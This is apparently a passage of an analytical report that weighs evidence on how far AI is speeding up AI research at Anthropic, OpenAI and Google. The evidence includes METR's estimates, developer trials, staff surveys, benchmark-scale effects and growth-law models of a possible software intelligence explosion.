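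Four methods come closer to an answer. The most common is to estimate what every other input contributed and credit AI with the rest. Suppose a developer's index rose by 10 points in one year and 19 in the next. Larger training runs added 3 points each year, so they explain none of the 9 extra points. Extra staff explain 1 point and a training method that people invented explains 0.8, which leaves 7.2 points, or 80%, for AI. But any error in the other estimates changes AI's share. If the new training method was really worth 3 points, AI's share falls to 56%.

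A randomised trial decides by chance which tasks people may do with AI. With enough tasks, the two groups of tasks differ systematically only in the use of AI, so the trial can measure AI's effect without modelling the other things that affect the work. But it measures the effect only on individual tasks, and a company's rate of progress depends on much more than how quickly its staff finish them.

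With staggered access, a developer gives a new model to some research teams a few months before the others, ideally choosing the teams at random. Suppose the teams with access go from 10 finished experiments a month to 18, while the teams without it go from 10 to 12. The model then explains 6 of the 8 extra experiments, and whatever helped every team, such as new chips, explains the other 2. This design can cover whole projects, but it understates the model's effect because the teams share code and results, so those without access also get some of the benefit.

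Analysts can also compare developers that use AI to different degrees. METR's ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. In any case, the comparison is weak evidence about AI's role, because the other leading developers also use AI in their research, so their results can't show what would have happened without it.

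### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the assessment, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on training, headcount and AI use. It guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary, adds that other causes probably contributed a lot in late 2025.

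One public reason for crediting AI is that METR is confident the acceleration did not come from the most obvious alternative, faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train the models). Training compute may still have grown quickly, but if it grew no faster than before, it helps explain why progress continued, not why it sped up. Other possible causes remain, such as more staff, more chips for experiments, better data and ideas that people had without AI.

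METR also relied on employee interviews and surveys. It interpreted these as suggesting that AI use doubled the pace of progress, but warned that they are hard to interpret. Staff described AI mainly as an assistant, though The Indian Express quotes METR as seeing "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

The redactions affect this question more than any other, because they cover METR's reasons for crediting AI. Outsiders can check whether the 80% figure is consistent with public data but cannot reconstruct it. Even Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, who agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research, found it hard to say exactly how much, according to ETV Bharat.

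#### Carrying the uncertainty through

A slope ratio of 1.9 means the new rate exceeds the old one by 0.9 times the old rate. AI's 80% share of that excess is 0.72 times the old rate, so the ratio attributable to AI is 1.72. The table repeats the calculation for the ends of METR's 95% interval and for other AI shares.

| Slope ratio | AI's share is 50% | AI's share is 80% | AI's share is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
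| 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.50 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 | 1.90 |
| 2.8 | 1.90 | 2.44 | 2.80 |

METR gave no interval for the share of the speed-up due to AI. If that share had a 95% interval from 50% to 100%, and its error was unrelated to the error in the slope, the combined interval for the AI-attributable ratio would run from about 1.3 to 2.5. The slope would still contribute most of the uncertainty. This interval also leaves out uncertainty about the method. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's slope ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analysis choices. With a slope ratio of 1.1 and an 80% share, the AI-attributable ratio would be only 1.08.

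80% is AI's share in October 2026, but 1.9 is an average over the preceding year. If AI's share rose evenly from 40% to 80% over that year, it averaged 60%, which gives an AI-attributable ratio of 1.54 for the whole year. So 1.72 probably overstates AI's contribution to the progress already made, though it may understate the contribution today if the current rate is above the year's average.

These numbers also matter for Anthropic's safety threshold, which depends partly on how fast the company would expect to progress without significant AI help. If the ratio is 1.9 and AI's share is 80%, Anthropic would have progressed at 1.18 times its old rate without the added AI help. Its actual rate would be 1.6 times that, well short of the doubling that this part of the threshold requires. At the upper end of METR's interval, it would be 2.06 times. Whether Anthropic has met this part of the threshold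 depends on AI's share as well as on the slope.

### Randomised trials with programmers

METR ran the best-known trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, according to the paper's abstract, which is reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%.

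The models in that trial were Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so its estimate of the speed-up is now out of date. Its finding about self-reports remains important, because most later estimates rely on people's impressions of their own productivity.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
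|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Later trial, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Later trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

An 18% cut in time means working about 1.2 times as fast, and a 38% cut means 1.6 times. Both intervals from the later trial include zero effect. But METR (2026) concluded in February that the data did not reliably show the true speed-up, because too many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

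A trial underestimates the average time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks that benefit most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 20% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three. The average saving is 32%. If the developer withholds those three tasks, the trial will measure a saving of only 20%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and those who ran several AI agents at once struggled to record their hours. METR thinks the estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI helped these developers, and only very weak evidence of how much that benefit had grown since early 2025.

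Allowing or forbidding AI for all of a developer's tasks would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit. But volunteers would be harder to find, and the experiment would need more of them to detect the same effect. METR is considering this design, along with fixed tasks and short, intensive experiments at higher pay. None of these would directly measure research at Anthropic, where people use stronger internal models and work on different problems.

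### Staff surveys

Surveys can cover recent models and people who refuse to work without AI, but the answers depend on what "more productive" means. Ryan Greenblatt separates several meanings in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

- Serial labour acceleration: how many times as fast everyone would have to work, in every activity and with no AI, to be as useful as they are now with AI.
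- Parallel labour acceleration: how many times as large the company would have to be, with similar people and no AI, to match its present output.
- Current work acceleration: how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI.

Current work acceleration can be very high without making research much faster. A researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in one hour instead of 20. The task is done twenty times as fast, but the researcher would never have built the dashboard by hand, and it may be worth little. A large parallel acceleration is also worth less than an equal serial one, because ten people who have to coordinate get less done than one person working ten times as fast.

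In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in the value of their work. Asked about earlier dates, they put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. But METR's first trial, which was under way in March 2025, found that AI slowed participants down. The survey respondents and trial participants were different groups, but the contrast is a reason to discount such answers.

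Anthropic has asked its own staff about this several times. In August 2025 it surveyed 132 engineers and interviewed 53. The engineers said they got more done and could completely hand over up to 20% of their tasks (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*). A later survey, quoted in the Mythos Preview system card, put the productivity gain at about 4 times. Greenblatt complained that the public knew almost nothing about how Anthropic had run this survey, including how it worded the question. His own low-confidence guess at the time was a serial acceleration of about 1.55, and he believed that well-informed Anthropic employees' estimates were closer to 1.5 than to 4.

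By October 2026, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Both figures came from informal Slack polls. According to Infobae, METR considered them very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because a gain for one employee does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

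The staff survey behind Anthropic's February risk report had a small sample and coarse questions, and METR found that Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could fully automate it, which the report's argument had overlooked. METR still agreed that the risk from the models in question was very low, but for reasons other than the survey results.

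### Code output and the share of work that Claude leads

Records of what people produce avoid the problems of self-reporting. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added about eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic warned that this figure was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

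Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to work out how much faster research became. He assumes that a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else, such as thinking, reading and discussion, and that AI helps only with the code. In the simplest version, called a Cobb-Douglas function after two American scholars who studied production,

*U* = *M*^*β*

where *U* is the gain in research output, *M* is the increase in code and *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, the gain is √8, or 2.83.

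The result barely changes if code and other work substitute for each other more or less easily than this formula assumes. If they substitute poorly, researchers shift time to other work once coding becomes fast. They must then be coding perhaps 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code, and their research output rises by a factor of 2.75. If code is a very good substitute, they spend 95% of their time on it and need to code only 4.2 times as fast to produce the same amount. Their research output then rises by a factor of 3.07.

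The result is much more sensitive to the share of time spent coding. Kwa set this at one half because that was roughly the median of the answers people gave him. A share of 30% gives a gain of 1.9, and 70% gives 4.3.

The new code may also be less valuable than the old. In METR's first trial, developers wrote 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines on tasks they did with AI. If AI code at Anthropic is 1.83 times as long for the same purpose, the increase falls from 8-fold to 4.4-fold, and Kwa's more detailed model, in which AI helps less with high-stakes code, gives a gain of 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers might also write code because it is quick or enjoyable rather than because it advances their work. After considering all this, Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though he notes that others at METR disagree with his modelling and conclusion.

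Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The company reported in September 2026 that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so some of the rise could come from later models rating Claude's role more generously. Having people rate a random sample of the same work, without telling them the dates, would help detect this.

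The speed-up from AI depends on more than the share of work it does. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly, without taking any human time, and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74 or 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be higher, since AI also assists with work that people lead. It could be lower if Claude mostly leads tasks that people would have skipped, or if supervising it takes up much of the time saved. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates Anthropic's data to Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027. Even if he is right, someone would still have to measure the speed-up.

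### From faster researchers to faster progress

Making researchers twice as fast does not make AI improve twice as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and part of progress comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers do not enlarge. Redwood Research sets out Greenblatt's calculation of both effects. He starts with research on algorithms:

*A* = *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

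*A* is the speed-up in algorithmic progress, *L* is the serial labour acceleration and *C* is the increase in computing power for experiments. If researchers work 4 times as fast with the same computing power, *A* is about 2.15. He credits algorithms with about two-thirds of ordinary AI progress and larger training runs with the other third. Overall progress is then

2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 = 1.75

times as fast. To double overall progress, algorithms must improve 2.5 times as fast, which requires researchers to be about 5.3 times as fast.

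Cotra reasons in the opposite direction, starting from the doubling that METR found. She estimates that algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress, and widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. She then assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, with an exponent of 0.5 each. The labour speed-up is therefore the square of the algorithmic one, or 4 to 9 times.

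The two calculations nearly agree because their assumptions are similar. Changing those assumptions has large effects.

| Labour exponent | Share of progress from algorithms | Progress if researchers are 4 times as fast | Researcher speed-up needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (Greenblatt) | Two-thirds | 1.75 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | Two-thirds | 1.7 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | Half | 1.5 | 9 |
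| 0.7 | Two-thirds | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| 0.3 | Two-thirds | 1.3 | 21 |

The labour exponent matters most because it determines how much a shortage of computing power holds back faster researchers. Greenblatt considers values of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times the 4-fold gain found in its survey, or roughly 40-fold. If two-thirds of progress comes from algorithms, that implies a labour exponent of about 0.25. With the exponent Greenblatt uses, a 40-fold acceleration would make progress more than 5 times as fast. Anthropic's model must therefore be more pessimistic than his, unless Anthropic assumed that the survey figure greatly overstated the true acceleration.

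#### Do the measurements fit together?

Greenblatt's formula can convert the increase in Anthropic's code into an expected speed-up, if Kwa's simple model is right and computing power for experiments is held fixed.

| Period | Code per person, compared with 2021–2024 | Researcher speed-up | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 | 1.4 |
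| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 | 1.5 |

The figure for late 2025 is far too small to explain a near-doubling of progress from October onwards, which supports METR's view that other causes mattered then. By spring 2026, AI help could explain a much larger part. Counting every line of AI code as fully useful probably makes these figures too high, but assuming that AI does nothing for the half of research that is not coding could make them too low.

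The same conversion shows how much faster researchers would have to be for AI alone to account for a given ratio. A ratio of 1.72 would require them to be about 3.8 times as fast, a ratio of 1.4 about 2.4 times, and a ratio of 2.44 about 8.1 times. Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 for the spring is near the bottom of that range. Greenblatt's earlier guess of 1.55 is below it and implies progress only 1.2 times as fast.

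The October polls gave a higher figure. If researchers really were 12 times as fast, the formula would put overall progress at almost 3 times the old rate. Cotra suggests that the figures may differ because Greenblatt's calculation leaves out an effect of faster research, which uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so each further improvement takes more work. She estimates that after several months of faster progress, researchers may need to be about 10 times as fast to keep progress at double its old rate. She notes that this closely matches the polls but calls her figure very uncertain. The match adds little support, because people's answers to a quick poll about their own productivity could easily be too high by a factor of 2 or 3.

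## Does a faster rise in benchmark scores mean faster progress?

A faster rise in benchmark scores means faster progress in general only if equal gains in score represent equal gains in ability and the abilities the benchmarks don't measure keep pace. The first condition is partly a matter of definition. For the second, the best evidence from real work covers periods too short or too early to test Anthropic's speed-up.

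### The same models on three scales

The slope ratio can change if an analyst stretches one part of the scale more than another, although it does not depend on the scale's zero point or unit. Suppose a developer releases a model every six months, and successive models answer 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of a benchmark's questions correctly.

| Months after the first model | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | Second year's gain divided by first year's |
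|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 1.0 |
| Logarithm of the percentage (base 2) | 5.64 | 5.91 | 6.13 | 6.32 | 6.49 | 0.75 |
| Log-odds | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 1.6 |

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. All three rows rank the models in the same order, but progress is steady in the first, slows in the second and speeds up in the third. Each scale has a sensible use. Percentages count the extra questions a model gets right, logarithms measure the proportional increase in correct answers, and log-odds give more weight to removing the last errors. The developer cut its failure rate by 40% in the first year, from 50% to 30%, and by about 67% in the second, from 30% to 10%.

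The ECI and Anthropic's AECI work on the log-odds scale, so they would show this developer accelerating. That scale is a convention. Benchmark results show which model is better, but how far apart the models are depends largely on the logistic function in the formula. A different S-shaped function might fit the same results about as well but space the models differently. This is the main argument that general capability has no natural unit.

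A sudden change of pace depends much less on the scale. Let *y* be the score on one scale and *f*(*y*) the score on another, with *f* a smooth, rising function. The rate of progress on the second scale is

*f*′(*y*) × d*y*/d*t*

where *f*′(*y*) is how much the second scale stretches the first at that score. The score just before a kink is the same as the score just after it, so *f*′(*y*) cancels out of the slope ratio. If a developer's rate doubles overnight, it doubles on every smooth scale.

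A gradual speed-up, by contrast, can appear or disappear depending on the scale. METR's ratio of 1.9 compares averages over two periods, and Anthropic's scores rose by more than 20 points in each. Noisy scores from a dozen models are not enough to tell whether the change between the periods was sudden.

### Can anything fix the scale?

One response is to measure AI ability by how long tasks take people. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon master each benchmark, and that scores on its harder replacement are not comparable with the old ones. Human completion time puts one-second and eight-hour tasks on the same scale, which is why Kwa and colleagues chose the time horizon.

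Human time has a true zero and a familiar unit, but analysts still have to choose whether to count hours or doublings. In hours, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, from about 5 to about 12, was larger than all earlier progress combined. Few people would describe a single version change that way. That is a good reason to prefer doublings, but it rests on intuition rather than measurement.

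Another possible anchor is effective compute, the computing power that an older training method would need to produce an equally good model. Anthropic's safety policy uses a similar idea when it multiplies growth in computing power by growth in the efficiency of algorithms. A doubling of effective compute has a clear meaning, but to measure it, researchers must estimate how the older method would perform at sizes nobody has trained, and that method may be unable to produce some newer abilities at any size. Effective compute also measures what goes into a model, so it leaves open the original question of whether each tenfold increase brings the same gain in ability.

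An analyst can also check whether the index predicts results on benchmarks that it leaves out. Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, that makes 2.8 doublings a year, the same rate that METR found for the 50% horizon since 2023, so the two measures agree well. Good predictions show that the benchmarks measure something in common. But a stretched version of the index would predict the time horizon equally well with a suitably curved formula, so only a preference for simple formulas favours one spacing over another.

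Comparing developers gives a more useful test. If a distortion of the scale explained all of Anthropic's speed-up, each point gained since October 2025 would represent only about half as much ability as an earlier point. Other developers' models should then also seem to speed up when they pass through the same scores. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, gives OpenAI's rate as 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the ECI. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only 17% higher, which is evidence against a large distortion, although the two rates come from different versions of the index.

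### Why benchmarks can pull ahead of other abilities

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score each attempt. A computer can run a program against tests thousands of times an hour, but judging whether a research plan is wise takes an expert, and experts may disagree. Models therefore get more practice on tasks with checkable answers. Benchmarks favour these tasks for the same reason. Naam calls this a selection bias away from the messiness of real work. METR's estimate for Anthropic likewise covers only well-specified tasks.

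Developers also train their models to do well on benchmarks. If they do so to the same extent every year, scores rise faster than general ability in both periods, and the slope ratio may change little. This training creates a false acceleration only if it adds more to scores in the later period. Suppose general ability improves by 10 points a year throughout, and training aimed at benchmarks adds 2 points a year at first and 8 later. Scores then rise by 12 points a year at first and 18 later, a ratio of 1.5, even though general ability improves at a constant rate. The lack of a speed-up on WeirdML fits this pattern, though that series is short. METR thought it possible that Anthropic had tuned its models to benchmarks less than its rivals had. If so, Anthropic's scores could have sped up partly because it caught up in this tuning, but no public data show whether it did.

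A change in the mix of benchmarks can also make progress look faster. Researchers write new benchmarks to separate the best current models, so the new ones tend to cover areas where progress has made the old tests too easy. Suppose models improve by 20 points a year at coding and 10 at everything else, and coding's weight in the index rises from a quarter to three quarters. The measured rate goes from 12.5 to 17.5 points a year, a ratio of 1.4, even though progress has not sped up in either area. Refitting the whole index does not fully solve this problem, because old models mostly lack scores on the new benchmarks. Running models from both periods on the same fixed set of benchmarks would solve it.

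### Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

The most detailed figures on how AI performs in a developer's own research come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). It used an AI-based classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at the tasks that staff gave them, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. The analysis left out uncertain outcomes and any point on the chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, but it gave no total sample size. A 35% success rate from 50 independent sessions would have a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 48%.

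The September report counted a task as a success even if a person had stepped in, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention. In November, OpenAI published an update, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, that estimated how often agents completed tasks on their own. The last two rows of the table below are rough calculations from those estimates, made by fitting METR's type of curve through the two groups of tasks, placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges.

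| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% | – |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50% reliability, the four success rates imply a doubling time close to the 4.3 months METR measured on its benchmark tasks, but at 80% the implied doubling time is more than four times as long. The 80% horizons are sensitive to small changes in the success rates because they are far shorter than the shortest tasks in the calculation. If the success rate on the longest tasks in October had been 32% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would be 28 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would barely change.

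Naam's case relies on the 80% horizon. He puts it at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after raising the reported figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He puts it at about 9 minutes for Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The horizons projected from ECI scores were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts, so the gap is widening.

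The size of the gap is weak evidence about acceleration. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by timing skilled programmers who are new to the task. Naam notes that a specialist in the field might be up to ten times as fast. A constant factor of 10, or even 33, would lower every horizon without changing the growth rate.

Slower growth would matter more, but four months is a short record. If Naam had five monthly readings, each with noise of a quarter of a doubling, the 95% confidence interval for the growth rate would be almost ±2 doublings a year. That would be precise enough to distinguish METR's 2.8 doublings a year from no growth, but not from half that rate. The period also includes a two-week pause in OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models and new restrictions on their use. Google's chart covers a single period, so it cannot show a trend.

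OpenAI warned that the mix of tasks may also have changed, according to iXBT. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs but only 25% of requests to write code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) lists rates in between, such as 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure. If staff made only monitoring requests and requests for code to run finished models, and the share for monitoring rose from half to three quarters, overall success would rise from 52% to 65.5% without any improvement in the agents. Staff might also give better agents harder work, which would hide real progress.

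### Thousands of ratings by workers

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence from outside software. The study tested 41 models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, on realistic examples of 6,648 kinds of task from the US Department of Labor's list of occupations. People with at least six months' experience in the relevant occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. An answer succeeded if it scored 7 or more, meaning that a manager would accept it without edits. The final data contain 60,845 ratings.

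The best models' success rate on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues also found no significant change of slope, but this slope describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, rather than how fast models improve over time. Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks.

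That finding does not mean that progress was steady over time. The main analysis assumes a linear trend in log-odds, and the less precise separate estimates for each quarter roughly follow it. The trend also begins after the probable break in spring 2024 and ends before October 2025, so the study cannot confirm or contradict either speed-up.

The study by Mertens and colleagues shows how strongly the apparent pace depends on the choice of measure. The length of task that models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than on METR's benchmark, while the failure rate took 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve. Both figures describe the same improvement, because success rates fall so slowly with task length that a small increase in success at every length greatly extends the tasks models can complete at a given rate. METR's curve of success against task length is about four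 times as steep, so the same rise in log-odds would double the task length only every 11 months. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

The flat curve also makes horizons short at high success rates. At 80% success, the predicted task length never exceeded about five minutes, similar to Naam's figures for OpenAI and Google. The test was easier than most jobs in some ways, because each prompt contained all the necessary information and the models never had to open a file or consult a colleague. But a 700-word limit may have hurt their performance on longer tasks.

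### The case for the benchmarks

Defenders of the benchmarks can accept much of this, because evidence that AI struggles with badly specified tasks doesn't refute a claim about well-specified ones. The workers' ratings also stop at models from August 2025, well before the unreleased models on which Mowshowitz bases his argument.

Benchmarks can also understate practical progress, as METR noted of the AECI. This could happen when a job takes many steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step job without error 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it does so 82% of the time. Its score on a benchmark of single steps would rise by only four percentage points. A log-odds scale gives that gain more weight, but may still not match the difference in usefulness.

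OpenAI's staff value their agents highly despite the modest success rates, perhaps because an agent that fails to finish a task alone can still do most of the work. In one internal poll, staff said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its headcount to keep the agents for three months. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports another internal poll, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. These polls show that the tools are useful, but each was taken only once, so they cannot show whether usefulness is growing faster than before.

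### What more data could settle

OpenAI could test whether real-work horizons grow more slowly than benchmark horizons by giving each new model the same sample of past research tasks. Using the same tasks would remove the effect of changes in what staff delegate. People could grade a random subset of the results without knowing which model produced them.

Repeating the workers' ratings with models from 2026 would test whether the speed-up extends beyond software. The success rate on 90-minute tasks would rise from 71% to about 78% after a year at the old pace, or to about 83% after a year at double that pace. With roughly 1,500 ratings per model, as in the study, each success rate would have a standard error of about 1.2 points if the ratings were independent. Testing a few models from each side of October 2025 could therefore reveal a doubling, unless success rates vary widely around the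 trend.

Which reliability level matters depends on how AI is used, so more data can't settle the question. A company that has people review everything its agents produce may care most about the 50% horizon, because a failed attempt does little harm. One that wants to run agents unattended needs the 80% horizon or a much stricter one. If the 50% horizon doubles every five months and the 80% horizon every nineteen months, the two companies can correctly reach different conclusions about how fast AI is improving for their purposes.

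The same is true of points, doublings and failure rates. A threshold such as "twice as fast" can be tested only on a stated scale, and the developer must choose that scale before seeing the scores. Otherwise the developer in the first example could truthfully report a slope ratio of 0.75, 1.0 or 1.6 for the same five models.

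## Is the rate itself still rising?

The data can't yet show whether the rate of progress is still rising. Anthropic's scores since October 2025 fit a rate that roughly doubled and then held steady about as well as they fit one that is still rising. Very fast compounding would become visible by early 2027, but slower compounding could take more than two years to detect.

If progress holds steady at twice the old rate, each year brings what used to take two. 80,000 Hours' *AI is now building AI twice as fast* describes what might happen if the rate kept rising. The same amount of progress, which recently took a year, would take six months, then three months, then six weeks. All the rounds after the year-long one would together fit into the twelve months after October 2026. No real technology could follow that sequence to its end, but even the first two or three rounds would leave evaluators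 very little time.

### The returns to research

Two effects compete when AI improves AI. Better software allows more research, because the same chips can run more AI researchers. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work. Economists describe this competition with a growth law that Charles Jones published in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

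(1/*A*) × d*A*/d*t* = *θA*^(−*β*)*I*^*λ*

*A* is software efficiency (how much software achieves with a given amount of computing power), *I* is research effort and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how strongly extra effort speeds up progress, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Their ratio, *r* = *λ*/*β*, is the returns to research effort. If doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress (*λ* = 1), software efficiency eventually doubles *r* times for every doubling of the total research effort so far.

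Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies this law to a future in which AI does all the research and computing power stays fixed. Suppose software has just doubled in efficiency, so the same chips now run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last. If *r* is 0.7, that is 2.7 times as much work, so twice as many researchers need 1.35 times as long. If *r* is 1.3, it is 1.7 times as much work, and they need 0.85 times as long.

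| Doubling of software efficiency | Months if *r* = 0.7 | Months if *r* = 1 | Months if *r* = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Second | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Third | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Fourth | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Fifth | 3.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| All five | 9.9 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

With *r* at 0.7 the speed-up fades, although software still becomes 32 times as efficient in ten months. Forethought thinks this might be similar to a year's gain in AI capacity today from software and hardware together. With *r* at 1.3 the speed-up compounds. The doubling times never add up to more than 6.8 months, so efficiency in the model becomes infinite by then. In reality, *r* would fall towards zero as software approached its physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those are.

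*r* alone determines whether progress fades or compounds, but *λ* also affects how fast. When *r* is 1.3, each doubling takes 15% less time than the last if *λ* is 1, but 8% less if researchers get in each other's way and *λ* is 0.5.

### How well do researchers know *r*?

Erdil and colleagues estimated *r* for several kinds of software.

| Field | Best estimate of *r* | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
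| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| The chess engine Stockfish | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 |

Only the interval for logic programs lies entirely on one side of 1. The first four rows each rest on a single average rate of improvement, with the number of people publishing in the field used as a proxy for research effort. With so little data, the results also depend on the prior. Erdil and colleagues stress that they could not check whether the growth law fits these fields.

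Stockfish has much better data, with 255 measurements of its efficiency and daily counts of the tests its developers ran. (The last interval in the table follows from a standard error of 0.15.) Dividing the annual growth in efficiency (55%) by the annual growth in testing (23%) gives an *r* of 2.4, about three times the estimate from the full model. This shortcut is reliable when both quantities have settled into steady exponential growth, which had not happened here.

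Steady growth also makes it hard to estimate *λ* and *β* separately. American productivity and the number of American researchers rose together between 1948 and 2014, with a correlation of 0.974, so the 67 years of data carry about as much information on the separate values as three independent years would. The ratio *r* is easier to estimate, but only if research effort drove productivity. When Erdil and colleagues tested that assumption, they could not reject the possibility that research effort, as measured, had no effect (p = 0.13).

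The same difficulty affects AI, where staff, computing power and capability have all grown quickly together. Suppose that each time the number of researchers doubles, software efficiency doubles twice and computing power for experiments doubles three times. Comparing software efficiency with the number of researchers alone suggests an *r* of 2. But with Greenblatt's exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power, researchers account for only 29% of the progress, and the return to labour alone is about 0.6. The same record can therefore imply an explosion or a fizzle, depending on how much of the past progress came from computing power.

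Forethought makes adjustments of this kind using judgement rather than measurements. Its best guess for AI software is an *r* between 1 and 4, which is higher than most of the estimates above because efficiency data leave out new capabilities and improvements made after the main training run. It lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 if computing power is fixed, because researchers could not keep running larger experiments. However, more efficient software would reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and AI researchers might learn more from small experiments. Long training runs could also slow the loop, but Forethought expects them to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, since developers could use some of the efficiency gains to shorten training.

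A small difference in *r* can determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. In Anthropic's example of ordinary progress, an 81-fold gain, or 6.3 doublings, takes two years. If AI did all the research with fixed computing power, an *r* of 1.2 would roughly halve the time for each successive 81-fold gain, as in the sequence of six months, three months and six weeks. With an *r* of 0.9, each gain would take 1.6 times as long as the last. Three of the five intervals in the table include both values.

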